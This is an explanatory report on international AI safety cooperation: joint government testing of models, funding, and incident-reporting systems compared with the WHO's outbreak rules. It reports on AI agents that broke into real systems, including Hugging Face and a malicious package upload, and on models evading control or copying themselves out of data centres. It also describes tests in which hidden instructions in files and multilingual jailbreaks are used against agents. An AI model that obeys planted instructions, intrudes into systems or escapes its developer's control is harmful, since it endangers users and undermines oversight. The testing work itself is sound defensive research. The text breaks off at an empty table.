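In April 2025, about 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore to agree on what safety research the world most needs. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of the meeting, divides this research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. The researchers also argued that competitors can share some safety knowledge without losing any advantage, as rival aircraft makers do. The document provides no funding and imposes no obligations, so its influence depends on whether funders follow it.

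The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and gives researchers computing time that few universities could afford. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft later joined, and by February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and supported 60 projects in eight countries. This is a sensible way to pay for a single best effort, but the sum is a tiny fraction of what developers spend on making models more capable.

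Companies also exchange safety work directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Most of these exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the companies hold back.

OpenAI and Anthropic were more open in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found two OpenAI models more willing than it had expected to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Each company learned something that its own tests had not emphasised. But all six of the forum's companies are American, so Chinese developers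 may learn of a flaw these companies find in a common technique only if somebody publishes it.

### How a safety finding can help a rival or a criminal

The same discovery can make a model safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers and also more useful, so a rival that learns the method to make its model safer also gets a better product.

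Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

- it could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere
- it could help a rival catch up with the leading country
- it could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks
- it could give a rival the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

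A rival laboratory already has experts and gains most from general methods, while a criminal wants something that works immediately, such as a trick for getting past a model's safety filters. Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately to its maker and publish it after the repair. The same approach can work for AI models that developers run themselves, but nobody can repair every copy of a model whose weights are public.

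A government deciding whether to share a safety method can compare what it gains with what it gives up. Sharing pays if

*d* × *H* > *L* + *M*

where *d* is the fall in the probability that the rival causes an accident that crosses borders, *H* is the harm that the accident would do to the government's own country, *L* is the value of the lead it gives up and *M* is the expected harm from misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method would cut the chance of an accident from 5 to 3 per cent and that an accident would cost 1,000. Sharing is then worth 20, and the government should share if *L* and *M* together come to less than that. But *d* is zero if the rival ignores the method. It can even be negative if safety worries were the only thing stopping the rival from releasing a dangerous model, and the method removes those worries without removing the danger.

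According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, during the Cold War. These devices prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet detonation could have killed Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the systems they protect.

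### Which research suits rivals

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of technical work against their four risks. They judged verification and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Example of joint work | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Methods for checking how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a hidden backdoor lets one side fake compliance | Easier |
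| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries bend the rules towards their own interests | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build harmful systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Shared tests for dangerous abilities | Tests reveal sensitive knowledge, or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms something one side has already claimed. A verifier checking a developer's statement about its training data needs to learn only whether the statement is true, while an evaluator trying to find out what data the model learned from may discover something new. Protocols are also well suited because they mostly record what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues include reviews of existing evidence in this group,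 which helps explain why American and Chinese experts could both work on the International AI Safety Report.

The ranking is the judgement of 22 researchers, including Bengio. They did not measure the risks or weigh them against the benefits, and an area that is easy to cooperate on may also do less to make any particular model safer. The risks also vary a great deal within each area. Rivals could share a test for biased answers, or the software that runs tests, with little danger, but sharing a test of whether a model can help design a weapon would be more dangerous. Rivals may also find it easier to develop a verification method together than to let inspectors into a working data centre to use it.

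Governments have so far cooperated most on evaluations, one of the harder areas, but mainly with allies, as in the joint tests by the British and American institutes. Academics are less cautious about working with rivals. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most of the Americans' papers had no foreign co-author.

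### Access to models as the benefit

Early access to a frontier model may be the closest thing in AI to the vaccines promised under the PIP Framework, because a country can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own software before attackers exploit them. Governments fought over that access throughout the summer of 2026.

G7 leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Tucker and colleagues note that in June the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and the suspension lasted 18 days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that by July Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks.

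American companies were in a similar position. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models, although a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were uncertain about the government's "trusted partner" programme.

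Even a close ally with an expert testing body could lose access to new AI models. In September, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By 11 October, it had reversed its block on British testing, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which cites The Telegraph.

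Access is therefore a weak benefit unless someone guarantees it in advance, as the PIP contracts do for vaccines. A contract with a developer would not be enough, because the developer's government could still block access, as India did when it stopped vaccine exports in 2021. The government itself would have to promise access and say when it could suspend it.

Credits for computing time, which the UN panel suggests could help local developers, have a similar weakness because a foreign supplier can cancel them. Chips inside the recipient's borders are harder to take back, but they can also be used to train dangerous models. Open weights give a country lasting access to a model and let it keep sensitive data at home, but anyone can remove the model's safeguards.

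Training people takes longer, but no foreign government can take away what they have learned. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the UN panel's brief on the subject, which found that access alone does not ensure that a country benefits, and that countries can build AI capacity without building frontier models. The panel's brief also highlighted safety tests that researchers develop with native speakers.

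Those tests may be the best basis for a fair exchange. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text, and safeguards designed around American habits may miss a scam that uses an East African mobile payment service. Developers need local knowledge to find such failures, so countries without a frontier developer have something to offer. In return, developers and richer governments could pay for local testing teams and give them secure access to models before release. The developer would get a safer product, and the country would keep specialists who can examine later models from any company.

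## What have governments learned by testing AI models together?

A Kenyan team wrote ten tasks about fraud, with references to the local mobile payment service M-Pesa, for an international exercise in July 2025 (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). This was the Network's third joint exercise. The Network's members are government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although it has several frontier developers.

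### Why "safety" left the name

The members launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described its members in its mission statement as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". They met again in San Diego in December 2025, gave the Network its present name and made the UK its coordinator, to lead work on shared guidance during 2026.

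Officials presented the change as a matter of focus. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed it to "evolving priorities" and the need for testing methods to keep up with the technology. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked mostly about wanting public trust as a basis for progress. The American explanation was more openly political. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American member, wrote that the United States takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026)).

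Neither government explained why the Network's new name omitted "safety". The regulatory news service MLex noted the omission in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), while UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) largely repeated the official explanation. Both governments had already dropped the word from the names of their own institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The Network's exercises had always been about how to test models, so its work changed less than its name.

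### The same model, three different scores

The members ran all three exercises under the old name.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
| Tasks | Public tests of arithmetic, reading and general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, plus hacking tests | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks, plus 119 hacking tasks with ten attempts at each |
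| Languages | 14, in the knowledge test | Ten | Nine, for fraud and data leaks |
| Graders | Software | One AI judge and human annotators, for the 699 prompts | Two AI judges and human annotators for fraud and data leaks, software for hacking |

The first exercise was deliberately easy. American, British and Singaporean testers gave Llama GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the best models had already mastered. Yet Singapore got a score of 89.9 per cent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported in *A Pilot Testing Exercise*. When the teams compared their code, they found that they had set different limits on the length of an answer and used different software to pick the final number from the model's text. A correct answer is marked wrong if the model runs out of room or the software looks in the wrong place. Once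 the teams had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

The teams deliberately gave Llama different prompts on a reading test. It scored 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions, 77.5 when Singapore added four worked examples, and 82.7 when the American team spent longer on its instructions and told the model to reason step by step. A regulator with a pass mark of 80 would have passed Llama only on the American result.

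### Ten languages

For the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked two models' answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, averaged across languages, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's, but does not disclose which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points.

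The averages hide larger gaps. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Some answers were too garbled to assess. For example, one model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent, and it replied with a muddled life story of a film star.

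The members also had Mistral Large attempt hacking tasks, about 800 times on a benchmark called Cybench and 130,000 times on one from France. This time they agreed on the prompts beforehand, so unlike in November, they didn't have to reconcile their results afterwards.

### Agents, and what a low pass rate means

The third exercise tested agents instead of chat. Some tasks asked an agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind was ambiguous, for example a request to email someone who shares a name with another contact. An agent passed the first kind of task by refusing, the second by ignoring the hidden instruction, and the third by completing the task safely or asking for clarification.

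Model A, the larger of the two, passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, from about 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. Model B averaged 23 per cent. The members suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, since pass rates were much higher in February. However, they used different models and tasks each time.

A low pass rate can also reflect incompetence as well as danger. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused the request, or if it tried to do the work but used a tool wrongly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. Model B did 8 points better on data leaks in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team that studied the Farsi results thinks this was because it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as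 they get better at the language.

Small differences between languages in these results mean little. The members ran each test only once, and with 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46 per cent, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, not counting any differences in translation.

In the hacking tests, British, Australian and EU teams varied the settings to see which ones affected the results. Each puzzle required an agent to find a hidden string of text. With a basic prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68 per cent of attempts on the Intercode benchmark but only about 10 per cent on Cybench. Model F's success rates were 57 and 8 per cent. The results therefore depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. Doubling the amount of text that an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), hardly helped.

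Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had an uneven effect. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent, while Model F's barely changed. Korean testers varied it between 0 and 1 in the fraud and data-leak tasks and found no significant effect on Model A. The key findings in the write-up of the hacking tests mistakenly list Model F as the model sensitive to temperature, which contradicts the write-up's own data, and the summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) repeats the mistake (UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*).

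Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle gave the name of a file as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, timeouts and similar faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. Better agents might have worked around these faults, but a government that took the scores as the limit of what the models could do might have underestimated the danger. The scores also don't show what current models can do, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year later.

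### Can an AI model do the grading?

People cannot read every answer in a large test, so evaluators increasingly use another model to grade them. In February 2025, an AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

Agents were harder to grade because the judge had to follow a whole series of actions. In July, the two judges disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks. The judges classified one task as innocent even though it told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts. The disagreement rates were similar in size to the gap between Model A's best and worst languages, which was about 24 points. Averaging cancels out some errors, but many remain because the judges were too lenient in most languages.

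Human annotators also could not always agree on whether a task was harmful. For example, they disagreed about one that involved sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A human label is a better check than a second model's label, but its reliability depends on how precisely the testers have defined harm.

### What the members now recommend

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight principles that the members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should have a clear purpose, choose settings that fit that purpose, check results for errors and publish enough for others to repeat the work. They should also report each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, give margins of error and consider different languages and cultures.

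The members turned some of this into detailed advice in July 2026, when they met in Seoul. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers other than the model's developer. In outline, an evaluator should:

1. Decide what the evaluation is for and define exactly what it measures.
2. Survey existing benchmarks and inspect their questions. Avoid any that are too easy or too hard to separate the models, and check whether a model may have seen the answers in training.
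3. Score every model by the same rules. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do.
4. Try out prompts on two to five questions, refine them on 70 to 80 per cent of the rest, and keep 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final score.
5. Record the temperature, the amount of reasoning allowed, the company hosting the model and whether its safeguards are on.
6. Run each question several times, and check any AI judge against human judgements on a representative sample.
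7. Label each version of the code, start with small trial runs and keep full logs.
8. Read transcripts for bugs, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test. Compare the results with published scores and report the uncertainty.

Several steps would have prevented problems in the exercises. A small trial run and a comparison with published scores might have exposed Singapore's low mathematics result at once. The fourth step is harder to follow with a small benchmark. Intercode has 79 tasks, so the Network's percentages, which it calls a rule of thumb, would leave an evaluator only about 16 to 24 for the final score, too few to tell two similar models apart.

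The guidance is also narrower than the members' experience. It covers ready-made tests with automatic grading, mostly of what a model can do. It excludes agents, attempts to defeat safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, which together made up most of the members' testing in 2025. It also leaves out how to interpret results. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

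Five questions remained open after San Diego, and individual members have since offered answers to three of them:

- Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? France's institute suggests working out which decision the results will inform, then starting with light tests.
- How much should they publish? Canada's favours as much as possible, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.
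- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools, rather than the model alone? Singapore's recommends realistic test environments and attention to how the system reached its result.

These papers are individual contributions. The joint guidance still lists as open questions what evaluators with few resources should prioritize and whether a version of an evaluation that uses less compute counts as good practice.

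Governments could not have approved a model based on these exercises. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat its results as an indication that any system is safe or fit for release. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) likewise says the third exercise aimed to improve testing, not to rank models. The Network's guidance is also voluntary. The Network cannot force developers to hand over models or members to act on bad results, and its advice would need to go through a formal standards body to become a technical standard.

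### Agreements between two governments

The Network's exercises used models that were already available, but governments have tested unreleased models in smaller groups. In November 2024, the British and American institutes published results from tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that they ran "separate but complementary tests", so the two teams shared findings but did not run a single joint evaluation.

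Britain and Canada renewed a similar partnership on 13 October 2026. They first agreed to work together on AI safety science in May 2024. Under the new version, the two governments will work towards compatible security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier AI can do and how to test it, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Sensitive reports can go through Five Eyes channels, which link the intelligence services of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The Network's six other members have no access to those channels, so a warning about a dangerous capability could reach Canada well before Kenya or Japan.

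The commitment is weakest on testing itself. Britain and Canada promise to establish the regular exchanges, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Neither country can guarantee the other access to American models, as Britain's dispute with the White House in September showed.

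## Could an alarm system for AI incidents work like the one for disease outbreaks?

Britain and Canada can warn each other about a dangerous AI capability through intelligence channels, but most governments have no agreed way to send or receive such warnings. For disease outbreaks, governments have the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 197 states. In 2005, after the SARS epidemic of 2003, governments rewrote the Regulations, which had covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, to apply to any event that could spread disease across borders, even if its cause is still unknown.

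### From a clinic to Geneva

The process begins when a clinic or local health office sees more illness or death than is normal for the place and time of year. Once an urgent report reaches the national authorities, they have 48 hours to assess it. They follow a flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which appears in full in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. For any other worrying event, officials ask four questions:

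1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. WHO should therefore hear about an outbreak at most three days after the national authorities do. The government sends the notification through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour.

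The threshold for answering yes is lower than the questions' wording suggests. According to the annex's examples, an event can count as having a serious impact before anyone has fallen ill, and it counts as unusual if its cause is unknown. Enquiries from foreign officials or the international press are enough to answer yes to the fourth question. A government that knows too little to answer should still keep WHO informed.

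WHO can also act on unofficial information, such as news reports and tips from doctors. It asks the government concerned whether the information is true, and the government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. WHO normally keeps official notifications confidential at first, but if a government refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO can tell other countries what it knows.

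WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected country, which has no veto. If they still disagree after 48 hours, an emergency committee of outside experts advises the Director-General. A declaration comes with recommendations on matters such as travel and screening. Governments can ignore these recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

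Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". A communicable disease reaches it if it meets all four of these conditions:

- it has spread widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
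- it requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action by whole governments and societies.

The new alert level creates few duties for now, because the Pandemic Agreement, which would add more, is not in force. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, initially rejected the amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve them first. Negotiators also turned down a lower alert level for events that need WHO's advice but are not emergencies.

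### Ebola, COVID-19 and Omicron

The Ebola epidemic that eventually killed more than 11,000 people began in Guinea in December 2013, but the government did not notify WHO until March 2014. In June, the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 deaths. That was 138 days after it had announced the outbreak, a longer delay than Guinea's in detecting the disease. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails from June in which senior WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency and worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

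WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a public notice that its China office found on 31 December 2019. It asked the Chinese government for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one a week later, on 30 January, after confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to about 7,800. Many governments still did little, and an independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month. Some acted only after 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, a term that then had no legal meaning under the Regulations. The new top alert level is partly a response to that confusion.

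South Africa followed the Regulations when it reported a heavily mutated coronavirus variant, found by its scientists, to WHO on 24 November 2021. The next day, Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and the European Union and the United States soon brought in restrictions too, against WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. The bans also threatened deliveries of the chemicals that South African laboratories needed to track the variant. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

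### Why a government might keep quiet

A government that considers only its own losses should report an outbreak if

*T* − *A* < *p* × *L*

where *T* is what travel and trade restrictions will cost it, *A* is the value of the help it will receive, *p* is the probability that others would discover the outbreak anyway, and *L* is the loss if they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restrictions cost 100, help is worth 20 and exposure costs 160, because the outbreak has grown and other countries no longer trust the government. Reporting then makes sense only if the chance of discovery is above 50 per cent. If help is worth 60 instead, a 25 per cent chance is enough.

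WHO's use of unofficial reports raises *p*, which is probably its best protection against secrecy. WHO has much less control over *T*, because the Regulations let governments go further than it recommends if they explain their reasons. Many countries wanted the 2024 amendments to limit this freedom, but the only change adopted lets the Director-General help the governments involved settle their differences. Under the fourth question in Annex 2, a high risk of travel bans is one reason a government must report an event, even though that same risk might make it reluctant to do so.

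### The treaty after Chernobyl

Governments find it harder to keep an accident secret when the evidence crosses the border. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected fallout. By September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) summarises the convention as requiring states to give immediate notice of an accident that may affect radiological safety in other countries.

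The Convention is simpler than the IHR. It sets no deadline in hours, has no emergency committee and makes reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. It can be simple partly because radiation detectors abroad make *p* close to 1 for any large release, but many AI incidents leave traces only in a developer's own logs.

The IAEA also helped create a scale from 0 to 7 that lets governments describe an accident in the same terms. The first rating can still be wrong. Japan initially rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4 and raised it to 7 a month later.

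### What AI developers have to report

Legislators have begun to create similar reporting duties for AI, but these apply to companies and do not extend across borders. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on incident reporting by frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply.

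| Rules | Deadline | What a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents |
| EU AI Act, through the code of practice | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
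| | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches |
| | 10 days | Deaths |
| | 15 days | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

Under the EU code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that this principle and the staggered deadlines encourage companies to share information quickly. The principle may ease a company's legal concerns about reporting, but customers could still leave when they learn of an incident.

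California's AI safety law did not cover the best-known incident of its first year, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules that revive parts of that bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, his office released the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

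The OECD is trying to make reports from different countries comparable. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is voluntary for countries. It lists 29 pieces of information to record, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts it.

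Few governments are ready to pass such reports on. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), using evidence up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for notifying other countries of AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Only about a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses at all. The assessment combined notification, case sharing and exercises in one indicator, so a country could score poorly despite having a working hotline. It also relied on public information and would have missed confidential channels. Governments have since promised more. The United States and China announced an incident channel in September, and a declaration signed in Paris in November includes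 shared alerts about serious incidents.

### Which incidents deserve an international alarm?

A common form does not tell a government when to use it. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tried to write the equivalent of Annex 2 for AI. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, and kept eight. In plain words, an assessor asks:

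1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is this type of incident within the system's scope?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it?
6. Could the harm spread across borders?
7. Is any of it irreversible?
8. Was it a near miss or a warning of something worse?

The result can be an escalation that calls for an international response, an alert that offers information or support, or no action. An alert is much like the lower alarm level that health negotiators rejected.

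The third question works like the list of diseases that are reported straight to WHO. An incident is escalated immediately if someone steals the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, or if an AI system gives expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon or evades its developer's control. Gomez and colleagues want these shortcuts because waiting for confirmed harm will often mean acting too late. A developer can see that its weights were stolen but usually cannot see what the thief does with them. Under SB 53, such a theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

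In a test on ten real incidents, the criteria led to escalation for five, including a campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Two incidents led to alerts, one of them about an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The other three led to no action, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

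An alarm system that judges incidents one at a time can miss harms that build up. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that roughly 560,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but no single event would have set off an alarm. The company with the evidence also often has the least reason to report it. Some influence campaigns can't be detected even by the company. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors uncovered a Russian operation that left no signal in any developer's systems.

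Ten incidents are too few to validate the criteria, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might reach different answers. WHO's questions also depend on judgement, but officials have had two decades of practice applying them to outbreaks.

### Can press reports stand in for official ones?

WHO's unofficial sources work because doctors and journalists notice sick people. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether press reports of AI incidents are as useful. It borrows from epidemic phases to define six phases for each type of AI harm.

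| Phase | What is happening |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are few and are not steadily increasing |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them fewer and milder |
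| Rare, mitigated | Controls work, and incidents are few and minor |

Self-driving cars offered a way to check data based on press reports, because companies that test them in California must report every collision. The researchers assigned each month to a phase twice, once using a public database built on press reports and once using the official records. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Press reports were therefore almost no help in identifying the phase shown by the official records. The number of vehicles also matters, because more driving brings more accidents even if each car becomes safer. AI developers rarely publish comparable figures on how much people use their models.

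Deepfakes have no official record, so the researchers adjusted their count of 296 incidents for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software. The adjusted rate jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data, while the raw count did not rise sharply until 2023. They link the jump to the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, so the cause is uncertain. They also found that risk fell after TikTok changed its rules in 2020, but that later measures such as the Bletchley Declaration had no beneficial effect. Many things changed at once, so this is weak evidence about any one measure. It does fit their wider point that regulators knew which company to contact after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, whereas deepfake software has thousands of anonymous users.

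Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide whether to raise the alarm, with data to help them, much as WHO's emergency committee does. The people running an AI alarm system could use press reports to decide where to ask questions, but they would need compulsory reports to know whether a danger is growing.

### Agreeing on a response beforehand

Ebola and COVID-19 showed that information can reach the right office without anyone acting on it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds the same weakness in AI developers' safety policies. The policies specify when a company will hold back a model or add safeguards, but include little about how it will work with other companies and governments if prevention fails. Preparing for a joint response is a public good, so companies are tempted to leave it to others.

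Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's data centre. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans setting out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut something down. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

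Experiments on climate cooperation give this idea some support. When players did not know how much they had to contribute to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes. Shared plans would remove a related uncertainty, about what others will do. But nobody has tried the registry, and companies may prefer vague plans that leave them freer to choose how to respond. Detailed plans could also show attackers where defences are weak, although Mengesha suggests that access might be limited to the organisations concerned and the coordinating authority.

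### Four questions for the hacks of 2026

OpenAI's agents entered real systems during tests in 2026, and so did agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July test. Anthropic also disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models broke into outside systems that their instructions had led them to treat as simulated. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The table applies WHO's four questions to three of these cases, replacing "public health impact" with "harm" and "travel" with "access".

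| Question | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | The UK institute's test | Anthropic's package incident |
|---|---|---|---|
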